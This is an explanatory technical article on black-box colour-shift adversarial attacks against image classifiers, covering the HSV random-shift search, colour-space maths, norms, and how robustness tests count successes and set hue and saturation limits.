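# Black-box colour-shift attacks on image classifiers

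## What a colour-shift attack is and what the attacker can see

A colour-shift attack is a way of testing an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker changes the picture's colours, over the whole image or region by region, but leaves the shapes unchanged. The goal is to make the classifier mislabel the picture while a person would still name the object correctly. For example, the classifier might label a frog "truck" after its colour is changed from green to violet. One of the earliest such attacks, the HSV random-shift attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), simply tries random colour shifts until one works. It needs no knowledge of the classifier's internal workings, which is roughly what "black-box" means, though the term covers several situations.

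### Labels, probabilities and adversarial examples

The classifiers in these tests are neural networks. A colour picture enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue (RGB). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put these numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 and set out the rest of the machinery in a form that most later work shares. The network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ … zₘ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

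pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax converts the classifier's logits into class probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability. If the logits for frog, cat and truck are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "frog". Two image datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and the usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes.

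An adversarial example, as the term is used here for colour shifts, is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong while a person still sees the right answer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary picture. The condition that a person still sees the right answer is important here because smearing a photograph until nobody can tell what it shows will also change the model's label, but reveals nothing about the model. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular one.

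### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A gradient gives, for every number in the picture, the direction in which a small change would most lower the correct class's score, so the attacker has little need to guess. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, acknowledges in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but it studies such attacks because they show how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

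An attacker without access to the model's weights can only query it, sending one picture and reading one answer each time. Under score-based access, the model returns its class probabilities, so even a failed attempt gives the attacker information. If a new tint lowers "frog" from 0.66 to 0.51, the attacker knows to keep shifting the colour in that direction. Under label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, the model returns "frog" both times, and the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless try. This limits a guided search but not the HSV random-shift attack, which only checks whether the label has changed. Queries also cost money and may attract attention, and much of the research effort has gone into reducing the number needed. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

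In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the picture using the gradients of a substitute model whose weights they have, then sends it to the target in the hope that both models share the weakness. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) describe an early method in which the attacker queries the target to label some training data, trains a substitute on those labels, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and submits the results to the target. Other transfer attacks never query the target while they build the picture.

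Authors use "black-box" for score-based, label-only and transfer attacks alike, which has led to at least one contradiction in the literature on colour. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents its recolouring method as a black-box attack because the attacker has no access to the target model's parameters. *GLoFool* (Agarla and Cavallaro, 2024) lists the same method as white-box. It reserves "black-box" for attacks that use only the attacked classifier's label, and a footnote explains that it classes any attack that exploits model parameters as white-box, whatever its inventors call it. Nobody disputes that Natural Color Fool uses the gradients of a substitute model. Yuan and colleagues base the term on access to the target model, while Agarla and Cavallaro base it on access to the model used to make the image.

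It seems clearer to reserve "black-box access" for an attacker who can query the target but cannot see its weights or gradients, and to refer to transfer separately. Whichever terms are used, judging a "black-box success rate" requires knowing which model supplied the information and what it returned. Survey categories don't always show this. For example, Mahmood and Rathbun put the recolouring attack ColorFool in a fourth, "non-traditional" group because of the size of its changes rather than what the attacker can see.

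### Measuring a change in pixel values

Most attacks on classifiers keep every change small, and "small" needs a definition. The usual ones are norms, which boil a list of changes down to a single number. Take a picture of three grey pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and two ways of altering it:

| Altered picture | Change per pixel | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23, 0.53, 0.83 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.052 |
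| 0.20, 0.55, 0.80 | 0, 0.05, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest single change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. Which alteration is smaller depends on the norm. A norm-bounded attack must keep its norm under a fixed limit, commonly an L∞ norm of 8/255 (about 0.031) for each colour channel. The alteration to all three pixels stays within this limit, but the alteration to a single pixel exceeds it. L2 limits also depend on the size of the picture. The same change of 0.03 to every number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has an L2 norm of 11.6.

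Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this about every distance they use and leave finding a better one to others. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, go further and regard a small norm as neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. Their example is a picture moved or rotated slightly. People barely see the difference, but nearly every pixel value changes, so the norm is large. A single pixel is enough to show that colour shifts have the same problem.

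### Hue, saturation and value

HSV is a rearrangement of RGB into three quantities closer to how people talk about colour. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, with grey at 0. Value is brightness, in the crude sense of the largest of the three RGB numbers. The documentation of the image library OpenCV, *Color conversions*, gives the formulas, with R, G and B between 0 and 1 and "min" for the smallest of the three:

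- V = max(R, G, B)
- S = (V − min) / V, or 0 if V is 0
- H = 60(G − B) / (V − min) if red is the largest
- H = 120 + 60(B − R) / (V − min) if green is the largest
- H = 240 + 60(R − G) / (V − min) if blue is the largest

H comes out in degrees. A negative result gets 360 added, and a grey pixel, which has no hue, gets 0 by convention.

An orange-brown pixel with RGB values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 has a value of 0.8, a saturation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and a hue of 60 × 0.2/0.6 = 20 degrees. Turning the hue by 120 degrees, a third of the way round the colour wheel, while keeping saturation and value fixed changes the RGB values to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a medium green. Red changes the most, by 0.6, so the L∞ norm of the change is 0.6. That is about 19 times the limit of 8/255, so an attack held to that limit could not try this image.

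Hue units vary, which can easily cause mistakes when reimplementing a published attack. Hosseini and Poovendran measure hue from 0 to 1, so the shift above is 1/3 in their units. OpenCV uses degrees for floating-point images but halves them for 8-bit images, so the same shift is 60 and hue wraps around at 180.

### Lab and colour difference

HSV is quick to compute but was never a model of the eye. Lab comes closer. Its L axis is lightness, from 0 to 100, and its two colour axes run from green to red (a) and from blue to yellow (b). The conversion first forms three weighted sums of the RGB values, scaled so that each equals 1 for white:

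- X = (0.412R + 0.358G + 0.180B) / 0.950
- Y = 0.213R + 0.715G + 0.072B
- Z = (0.019R + 0.119G + 0.950B) / 1.089

It then takes cube roots, with a straight-line formula in place of the cube root for very dark colours:

- L = 116 ∛Y − 16
- a = 500(∛X − ∛Y)
- b = 200(∛Y − ∛Z)

The colour difference ΔE between two colours is, in its original 1976 version (ΔE76), the straight-line distance between them in this space:

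ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

From the brown pixel to its green replacement, L goes from 55 to 73, a from 37 to −61 and b from 46 to 40, so ΔE is about 100. The green is lighter than the brown, even though value stayed at exactly 0.8, because the eye is more sensitive to green light. Hosseini and Poovendran chose HSV because, they say, it separates colour from the structure of the object, which they identify with brightness, but it does so only approximately. This is one argument for working in Lab, where an attack can change a and b while holding L fixed. Agarla and Cavallaro report that ColorFool does this.

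Those ΔE figures assume that the software first undoes the gamma encoding, the non-linear scale on which ordinary image files store brightness. OpenCV's printed formulas do not show that step, and following them exactly gives a ΔE of 64 for the same two pixels. Revised versions of ΔE from 1994 and 2000 correct for uneven spacing in Lab. People begin to notice a ΔE76 of around 2, but beyond about 10 this straight-line distance tracks perception poorly. The figures in Agarla and Cavallaro's comparison of colour attacks lie between 21.5 and 43.9, so a ΔE of 40 there may not look twice as different as a ΔE of 20.

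### Two versions of the problem

Hosseini and Poovendran set out side by side two problems that an attacker might be trying to solve. Write F(x) for the label the model gives to picture x. The smallest-change problem is to find an alteration δ that

minimises ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

where ‖δ‖ is one of the norms above. Norm-bounded attacks solve a close relative of it: they fix the limit in advance and look for any label change inside it. The same-object problem drops the norm. Writing Ω for the human visual system, it is to find a picture x* such that

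Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

Any alteration will do, however large, so long as people still see the same thing.

A computer can check every part of the smallest-change problem, and two laboratories can compare their answers, but the norm is a poor substitute for human judgement. The same-object problem captures what we care about, but nobody can run Ω on a computer. A colour-shift attack therefore replaces Ω with a rule of thumb. Hosseini and Poovendran appeal to "shape bias", the finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and assume that a picture with its shapes intact still shows the same object. This is surely right for a truck, but it may not be for a lemon that has turned green, in which case a model that answers "lime" has made no mistake. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples (2018)* proposes a contest with no norm limit, in which human judges instead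 decide the true class of each submitted picture.

Researchers also disagree about how much Ω should demand. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an indistinguishable change, which nobody could detect even with the original alongside, from a content-preserving one, which can be obvious as long as the subject remains the same. Turning a frog violet preserves content, but anyone asked whether the picture had been edited would say yes. Yuan and colleagues also require the altered picture to look natural. That standard is much harder to meet, and *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such pictures on human viewers, reports that people easily tell the output of unrestricted attacks from authentic images.

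The formulas also differ in a smaller way that affects every success rate. Hosseini and Poovendran compare the new label with the model's own earlier label, F(x), while Yuan and colleagues compare it with the true label. These earlier and true labels match only where the model classified the original picture correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the classifier VGG-19 misclassifies 11.4% of the unaltered pictures, and their definition counts those as successes even with no colour change.

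### Who runs these tests

So far, most of the people making these attacks are academic researchers, and they give two reasons. Hosseini and Poovendran want to compare a model's vision with a person's. If a classifier no longer recognises a frog once the frog is violet, it has learned something other than the shape of frogs. They are also concerned with security, because many defences filter out small, noise-like changes, and a smooth shift of the whole palette contains none to remove. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) similarly argue in *ColorFool* that small-norm attacks do poorly against unfamiliar classifiers and against denoising. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a public contest for attacks with large, visible changes, held on the grounds that a real attacker has no reason to keep changes small.

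Real attackers sometimes make crude, visible edits. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with odd cropping or a strange border. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without using optimisation. Neither case involves a colour shift, so the evidence that criminals would use one is indirect, but changing an image's tint is about as easy as cropping it and is also a crude, visible edit.

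Someone who tests their own model before release only wants to know how easily it breaks. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. If the model misclassifies a frog tinted violet, that proves the weakness exists, but if a thousand tints all fail, either the model is robust or the search may have been poor.

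## Running the basic search over one hue shift and one saturation shift

The HSV random-shift attack reduces the same-object problem to a search over two numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran add one amount to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leave the value unchanged. They draw both amounts at random, query the model with the shifted image, and try again if the label has not changed, up to a thousand times per image. The attack has almost no settings, which makes it a convenient first test, but the results depend on how the tester runs it and counts successes.

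### Why change only the colour

Hosseini and Poovendran base the attack on the shape bias, which comes from studies of how children learn words. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of research on it in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. In the standard experiment, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it something like "a dax", and asks which other objects are also a dax. By about age two, children systematically choose the object with the same shape over one of the same material or size. Landau, Smith and Jones published this finding in 1988, and Hosseini and Poovendran cite it.

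Kucker and colleagues regard shape bias as robust, but it supports the attack only indirectly. They describe it as a first best guess about what a new name covers, and report that children and adults rely on shape more for new categories than for familiar ones. Someone looking at a violet frog is recognising a familiar kind of animal rather than learning a new word, and people have several ways to do that (a paw sticking out from under a blanket is enough to identify a dog). That probably helps the attacker, since a viewer who loses the colour cue still has others. But this argument differs from the one in the 2018 paper, which contrasts shape with size and texture in its introduction and with colour in its method section.

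Hosseini and Poovendran add that networks trained on ImageNet show a shape bias too. However, in an influential later experiment, networks shown pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture mostly classified them by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this design favoured texture. They instead removed one cue at a time and tested both networks and twenty people. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% when the pieces were shuffled. This suggests that the network used mostly local shape, and depended on it far more than people did.

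The attack can succeed on a network that uses shape, as long as the network also gives colour enough weight for a new tint to change its decision. The new label counts as a mistake because people judge objects mainly by shape, but that may not hold for some images besides the lemon that turned green. Burgert and colleagues find that models for medical images rely heavily on colour, and a doctor may well do the same, so changing the label on a recoloured tissue sample could be reasonable.

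### The algorithm

With value fixed, an attacker could still choose a new hue and saturation for each pixel separately. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels on each side, that would leave 2,048 numbers to choose, but Hosseini and Poovendran point out that the results would contain visible noise. Shifting all pixels by the same amount avoids most of this, because neighbouring pixels of the same colour stay the same as each other. Their problem is then to

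minimise |δS| subject to F(x*) ≠ F(x),

where x* is the picture x after a hue shift δH and a saturation shift δS. Only the saturation shift counts as a cost, since large ones make a picture grey or garish. The search goes as follows, with hue, saturation and value all on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. Query the model with the original picture and store its label, F(x).
2. Convert every pixel from RGB to HSV.
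3. Draw one hue shift δH at random between 0 and 1, and one saturation shift δS from a range around zero that starts with no width and grows with each trial.
4. Give every pixel the new hue (H + δH) mod 1 and the new saturation S + δS, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Keep its value.
5. Convert the picture back to RGB and query the model.
6. If the label differs from F(x), stop and return the picture. Otherwise go back to step 3, and give up after N trials.

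"Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, so a hue of 0.9 shifted by 0.3 becomes 0.2. Hue is measured around a circle that starts and ends at red, so a hue shifted past 1 continues from 0. Saturation runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't wrap around, so a result of 1.15 becomes 1 and −0.1 becomes 0.

Each trial starts from the original picture. If the code instead shifts the output of the previous trial, errors from clipping accumulate. Once a pixel reaches zero saturation, it loses its hue, and no later shift can restore it.

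The search only approximates the minimisation problem. It returns the first picture that changes the label, even if another hue would have changed it with a smaller saturation shift.

### One pixel worked by hand

A third of a turn changed the orange-brown pixel in the discussion of HSV from (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.4). The old red value became the green, the old green became the blue, and the old blue became the red. A third of a turn reorders the values of every pixel in this way. This reordering is one of the possible results of channel shuffling, which Burgert and colleagues use to suppress colour. Most other turns produce new numbers. A sixth of a turn, for example, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2).

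Suppose a draw combines that hue shift, δH = 1/3, with δS = −0.25. Hue goes from 20° to 140°, and saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Green is the largest channel, so it equals the value, which is fixed at 0.8. Red is the smallest, at value × (1 − saturation) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because 140° is a third of the way from pure green (120°) to cyan (180°), blue is a third of the way from the smallest channel to the largest, at 0.4 + 0.4/3 = 0.533. The new pixel is (0.4, 0.8, 0.533), a paler green.

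A hue shift alone leaves a white pixel white, but its hue counts as 0, so combining δH = 1/3 with δS = +0.25 turns it into (0.75, 1, 0.75), a pale green. Any positive saturation shift therefore gives all the white and grey areas of a picture the same tint. The effect is worse in almost-grey areas, where small amounts of camera noise give pixels unrelated hues. Raising their saturation turns this invisible variation into coloured speckle.

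Keeping value fixed doesn't always preserve shapes either, although the attack is supposed to leave them in place. Pure red and pure white both have a value of 1, so a saturation shift of −1 turns the red white, and a red letter on a white sign disappears. A shift that large can only occur near the end of the search.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with N = 1,000. VGG16, a standard image network, labelled 93.6% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 5.7%. The published examples include an airplane labelled "dog", a frog labelled "ship", and a truck labelled "automobile". Trucks and automobiles are similar, but most of the examples involve less similar classes.

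Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained, to check that the colour shifts weren't just adding the kind of noise that such training resists. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. (They report 8.4% in their results but 8.6% in their introduction, even in the published workshop version.) Resistance to small pixel changes evidently gave this network very little protection. A VGG16 trained on colour-shifted pictures did much better, with 69.1% accuracy under attack.

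In the targeted version, the search must make the model return one particular wrong label. This succeeded in 35.4% of cases, counting only pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each picture, and 35.4% of nine is 3.2, which matches the paper's statement that colour shifts can move a picture into more than three other classes on average. One picture of a horse was classified as a bird, a cat and a frog under three different shifts. This gives an attacker quite a lot of control with only two numbers to adjust, though an attempt to get a specific label will fail about two times in three.

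These 2018 results are for very small pictures with only ten possible labels, and they do not carry over directly to larger ones. *SCOOTER* tested the attack on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where it succeeded on only 14.2% of the pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran say that the originals are recognisable in all the adversarial images, and show a few samples, but they did not test whether people could still name the objects. The 5.7% is therefore accuracy on pictures that they assume people would still name correctly.

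### Why the first trial does not predict the tenth

For more than 14% of the pictures, VGG16 changed its label on the first trial, which shifts only the hue. The 14% can be treated as the chance of success on every trial only if all pictures are equally vulnerable. Under that assumption, ten trials would fool the model on 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 78% of pictures.

Let p be the share of the hue circle that fools the model on one particular picture. If p is 0.5, the attack will probably succeed within a trial or two. If p is 0, no number of hue shifts will help. The chance of at least one success in k trials is

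1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the expected success rate on a test set is the average of this over its pictures. Here are four invented test sets that all have an average p of 14%:

| How vulnerability is spread | 1 trial | 10 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture has p = 0.14 | 14% | 78% | 100% |
| 20% of pictures have p = 0.5, the rest 0.05 | 14% | 52% | 99.5% |
| 28% of pictures have p = 0.5, the rest 0 | 14% | 28% | 28% |
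| 14% of pictures have p = 1, the rest 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

For a given average success rate per trial, the success rate after several trials is always highest when every picture is equally likely to be misclassified. If some pictures are more vulnerable than others, extra trials are wasted on those that would have been misclassified anyway. A first-trial rate of 14% is therefore compatible with anything from 14% to 78% after ten trials. Saturation has little effect this early, since the shift at the tenth trial is at most 0.009. By the end of the search, the saturation shifts are large and can cause errors even on pictures that no hue shift would affect. How success grows with the number of trials has to be measured, and Hosseini and Poovendran publish the full curve.

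The same reasoning applies to tests that make only one random change per picture. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, gave each picture in the ImageNet validation set one random hue shift from the full colour circle, which is in effect the first trial of the HSV random-shift attack. Among pictures that the model had originally classified correctly, the shift changed the result for 14.6% with a ResNet-50, 33.6% with ViT-MAE, and only 2.1% with the largest version of DINOv2. The 2.1% is impressive, but it measures the effect of one random colour change, and an attacker can keep trying. Ten hue trials could raise it to as much as 19%, and for a thousand trials the formula gives no useful upper limit.

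### Running the test and counting the results

The attack needs only the model's predicted labels, and it draws each random shift without using earlier results. A tester can therefore draw one list of a thousand shifts in advance, send the pictures in batches, and use the same list on every model, so that no model looks better than another because of lucky draws.

The main choice is when to stop. Stopping at the first wrong label uses the fewest queries, and most of them then go to pictures that the model labels correctly in every trial. If 570 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures stay correctly labelled through all thousand trials, they alone use 570,000 queries. Running every trial on every picture would take ten million, but it shows what share of the shifts fools the model on each picture and lets the tester keep the mildest shift that does. The full run seems worth it for a small model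 on the tester's own computer, but usually not for a paid service.

The most common counting mistake is to include pictures that the model already misclassified, as Yuan and colleagues do. *SCOOTER*'s definition of a successful attack excludes them, along with pictures that have more than one valid label, where the "wrong" answer might name another object in the scene. ViT-MAE misclassifies 47.7% of the unmodified ImageNet validation pictures, so if Zimmerli and colleagues had counted those as successes, their single hue shift would have scored about 65% instead of 33.6%.

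A subtler problem arises when the stopping rule compares each new label with F(x) instead of the true label. If the model initially labels a cat "dog", the search stops as soon as the label changes. The new label may be "cat", in which case the attack has corrected a mistake. This makes it hard to work out an exact success rate from Hosseini and Poovendran's accuracy figures. VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, so the attack worked on at least (93.6 − 5.7) / 93.6 = 93.9% of the pictures VGG16 had classified correctly. The true figure is higher if the remaining 5.7% includes pictures that VGG16 had misclassified before the colour shift. For the adversarially trained network, the minimum is 90.4%.

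Zimmerli and colleagues measured how much this matters for their own attacks, on 36 models and 19 kinds of altered picture. Estimates from the drop in accuracy were too low by 3.1 percentage points on average, because some wrong answers became right. The simple solution is to query every original picture first, drop the ones that the model misclassifies, and report success as a share of the rest. The true label and the model's first label are then the same, so the stopping rule can use either.

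Other mistakes weaken the attack and so make the model look robust. If the code draws a hue shift between 0 and 1 but passes it to a library that expects degrees, no pixel's hue changes by more than one degree and almost every trial will fail. Clipping hue instead of wrapping it turns every hue past the end of the scale red. The shift also has to come before the model's preprocessing, as it does in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, because many models rescale their inputs to a range that includes negative numbers, for which the HSV formulas are not valid.

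"Changing the saturation" can also mean two operations. Hosseini and Poovendran add a fixed amount to it, while Zimmerli and colleagues multiply it by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Addition tints grey pixels, which multiplication leaves unchanged, so results from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

Two quick checks catch many errors. The first is to convert the pictures to HSV and back with both shifts at zero, which should leave every label unchanged. The second is to reload each successful picture from its saved file and query the model again before counting it. Ordinary image files round each channel to one of 256 levels, so a picture that barely fools the model may no longer do so once saved.

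### Another attack with the same name

Papers use different names for the HSV random-shift attack. *SCOOTER* calls it "SemanticAdv", or "SemAdv" for short, which is also the name of an unrelated method from Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*. Their method uses a generative model to edit one attribute of a face, such as hair colour or expression, then blends the internal representations of the original and edited faces until a face recognition system identifies the person as someone else.

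Qiu and colleagues report a 67.7% success rate against a commercial face verification service that they did not query while making the pictures. This is a targeted transfer attack on a different task, so the figure does not apply to random hue shifts. When a results table lists "SemanticAdv", the quickest way to tell which attack it means is to check whether it cites Hosseini and Poovendran (colour shifts) or Qiu and colleagues (faces).

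## Setting the limits of the hue and saturation search

A search over hue and saturation can only find failures within the range of colour shifts it is allowed to try. A classifier that looks robust when the range allows only faint tints can look fragile when a green frog may turn violet. Whole-image attacks set the range in four ways. They allow the full hue circle, keep each shift inside a fixed interval, widen the interval with each trial, or reject any picture whose measured colour difference from the original is too large. The HSV random-shift attack uses the full circle for hue and a widening interval for saturation.

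### The full hue circle

The main argument for allowing every hue is that any narrower limit is arbitrary. If people name objects by shape, a violet frog is as much a frog as a slightly bluish one, so there is no obvious angle at which to limit the hue shift. Using the full circle also makes tests easier to compare, because they share the same hue range.

The argument fails when the correct label depends on colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tests robot-control models on a task that depends on an object's colour, so changing the hue could change which object is correct. Its training method, ChromaGuard, therefore keeps hue fixed but varies value, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely. Robots trained this way completed 88.8% of their tasks under a spotlight attack, compared with 45.0% when the training varied value and saturation less. Someone testing a classifier can fix the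 hue for classes that differ mainly in colour, such as lemons and limes, and search over saturation alone.

### Fixed intervals

A fixed interval allows the same shifts on every trial, whatever the query budget. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) sets such intervals for a benchmark that combines changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reuses them to compare network designs. The table lists these intervals alongside the ranges from 2018 and from the 2025 data-scaling study.

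| Source | Hue shift | Saturation change | How the test picks a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran, attack | 0 to 1 turn | adds between −i/N and i/N at trial i, with N = 1,000 | random search over both, up to 1,000 trials |
| Hosseini and Poovendran, training pictures | 0 to 1 turn | adds between −1 and 1 | random draw of both |
| Hsiung and colleagues | −π to π radians | multiplies by 0.7 to 1.3 | gradient search, 10 steps for each kind of change |
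| Sun and colleagues | −π to π radians | multiplies by 0.7 to 1.3 | gradient search, 1 step |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | −0.5 to 0.5 turn | multiplies by 0.1 to 1.9 | one random draw, hue and saturation tested separately |

All the hue ranges cover the full circle but are expressed in different units. The tests differ in their saturation ranges and in how thoroughly they search.

The benchmark's hue interval allows a much stronger attack than its saturation interval, so a combined search within these limits mostly tests hue. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the hue attack lowered GoogleNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 81.2%, but the saturation attack lowered it only to 92.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the hue attack lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 39.6%, and the saturation attack lowered it to 70.9%.

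Both papers write the hue formula with clipping instead of wrapping. Clipping makes −π and π produce different images, although they are the same hue rotation, so anyone who reuses the intervals should check whether the code also clips.

### Adding to saturation or multiplying it

A saturation limit of 0.3 can mean adding up to 0.3 or multiplying by up to 1.3. The results, after clipping to the range from 0 to 1, are quite different:

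| Original saturation | Add 0.3 | Multiply by 1.3 | Subtract 0.3 | Multiply by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the saturation by k adds (k − 1) times its original value, so dull colours barely change. Adding a constant makes a dull colour vivid, and subtracting 0.3 turns every pixel with a saturation below 0.3 grey. No additive limit is equivalent to a multiplicative one, because the conversion depends on each pixel's original saturation. Multiplying seems the better default for pictures that should still look like photographs, but reproducing the 2018 results requires adding.

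The effect of a saturation shift also depends on the colour space. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) adds to saturation in HSL, a relative of HSV that uses lightness (the midpoint of the largest and smallest RGB values) in place of value. Adding 0.2 to the saturation of the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) gives (0.8, 0.29, 0.04) in HSV but (0.9, 0.37, 0.1) in HSL. The HSL shift changes the largest channel, which the 2018 attack holds fixed.

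### An interval that grows with each trial

Hosseini and Poovendran widen the saturation interval gradually to favour small shifts. At trial i of a planned N, counting from 0, the attack draws the saturation shift δS evenly between −i/N and i/N. The average size of the shift is then

i / 2N,

and the chance that it stays within some limit s is

min(1, sN/i).

With N = 1,000, every shift stays within 0.1 for the first hundred trials. The chance of a shift that small falls to 20% by trial 500 and 10% by the last trial. Over a full run, these chances add up to about 330 trials with a shift of 0.1 or less, compared with about 100 if every trial drew from the whole range. The growing interval therefore concentrates the search on mild changes without ruling out strong ones, and the tester doesn't need to choose a cut-off.

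The drawback is that the limit now depends on the planned budget. Here are the first 100 queries of three runs that differ only in N:

| Planned trials (N) | Largest possible shift | Average size of shift | Chance that the 100th shift is within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 500 | 0.198 | 0.050 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 10% |

A tester who plans 100 queries tries shifts about ten times as large, on average, as one who plans 1,000 and stops after 100. The first tester will probably fool the model more often, but with worse-looking pictures, so the two success rates after 100 queries are not comparable. To compare a short run with the start of the published 2018 curve, a tester must keep the planned number of queries, N, at 1,000 and stop after 100.

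*SCOOTER* describes the number of trials as the attack's only parameter and also sets it to 1,000. It controls both how many times the attack tries and how fast the interval widens, so a curve of success against trials mixes the two effects. A late rise might mean that the search found a rare hue, or that it had only just reached the large saturation shifts.

Because the interval grows, the attack also tends to use milder shifts on fragile models, which fail early, than on robust ones, which fail only after the interval has become wide. At trial 800 of 1,000, one draw in four lowers every pixel's saturation by at least 0.4. This may be why the attack's successful pictures in *SCOOTER*, which used an adversarially trained model, tend to look greyish. Comparing how natural the pictures look across models therefore partly measures the models' robustness.

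### A cap on measured colour difference

The same hue and saturation settings can change one picture far more than another, so limiting them does not limit the colour difference equally across pictures. An attack can cap that difference directly by sending a shifted picture to the model only if its measured difference from the original is below the cap. This check uses no queries, because the tester already has both pictures. Some attacks instead set limits by type of region, or penalise dissimilarity during a guided search.

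*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) sets its limit in Lab because distances in RGB do not match the differences that people see. It uses the straight-line distance ΔE76, since the revised formulas are complicated and do not correspond to a simple distance in any colour space. That matters to an attack that computes gradients. A random search only has to evaluate the formula, so it can use the more accurate CIEDE2000, the revision from 2000. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rough guide to its values:

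- below 1, people cannot see the difference
- from 1 to 2, they can see it if they look closely
- from 2 to 10, they can see it at a glance
- above 10, they see different colours

The right cap depends on which claim the tester wants to make. A cap of 2 tests whether the model withstands changes that a viewer would probably miss. For the same-object problem, even a cap of 10 is too strict, because it would rule out the violet frog.

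These values describe pairs of colours, so the tester also has to combine thousands of pixel differences into one number. An attack can keep the mean low while greatly changing a small area. If a flower covers 5% of a grey photograph and its colour changes by 40, the mean difference is only 2. With the maximum, one noisy pixel can rule out an otherwise mild shift. A high percentile, such as the difference that 95% of pixels stay below, is a reasonable compromise, although it would also miss a flower slightly smaller than this one.

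### Grey pixels have no hue

Adding saturation can tint grey pixels even when the limits on both shifts are tight. Suppose a tester limits hue shifts to 10 degrees and saturation shifts to 0.1. Adding 0.1 of saturation with no hue shift leaves an orange-brown pixel orange-brown, with a CIEDE2000 difference of about 3.6. The same change can turn a white wall pink, because its stored hue is 0, which means red. The difference for the white pixel is about 11, which makes it a different colour by the rough guide above.

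Mohapatra and colleagues' HSL formula has a related problem. It divides by the pixel's original saturation, so a grey pixel gives zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose the output. The sensible choice is to leave the pixel grey.

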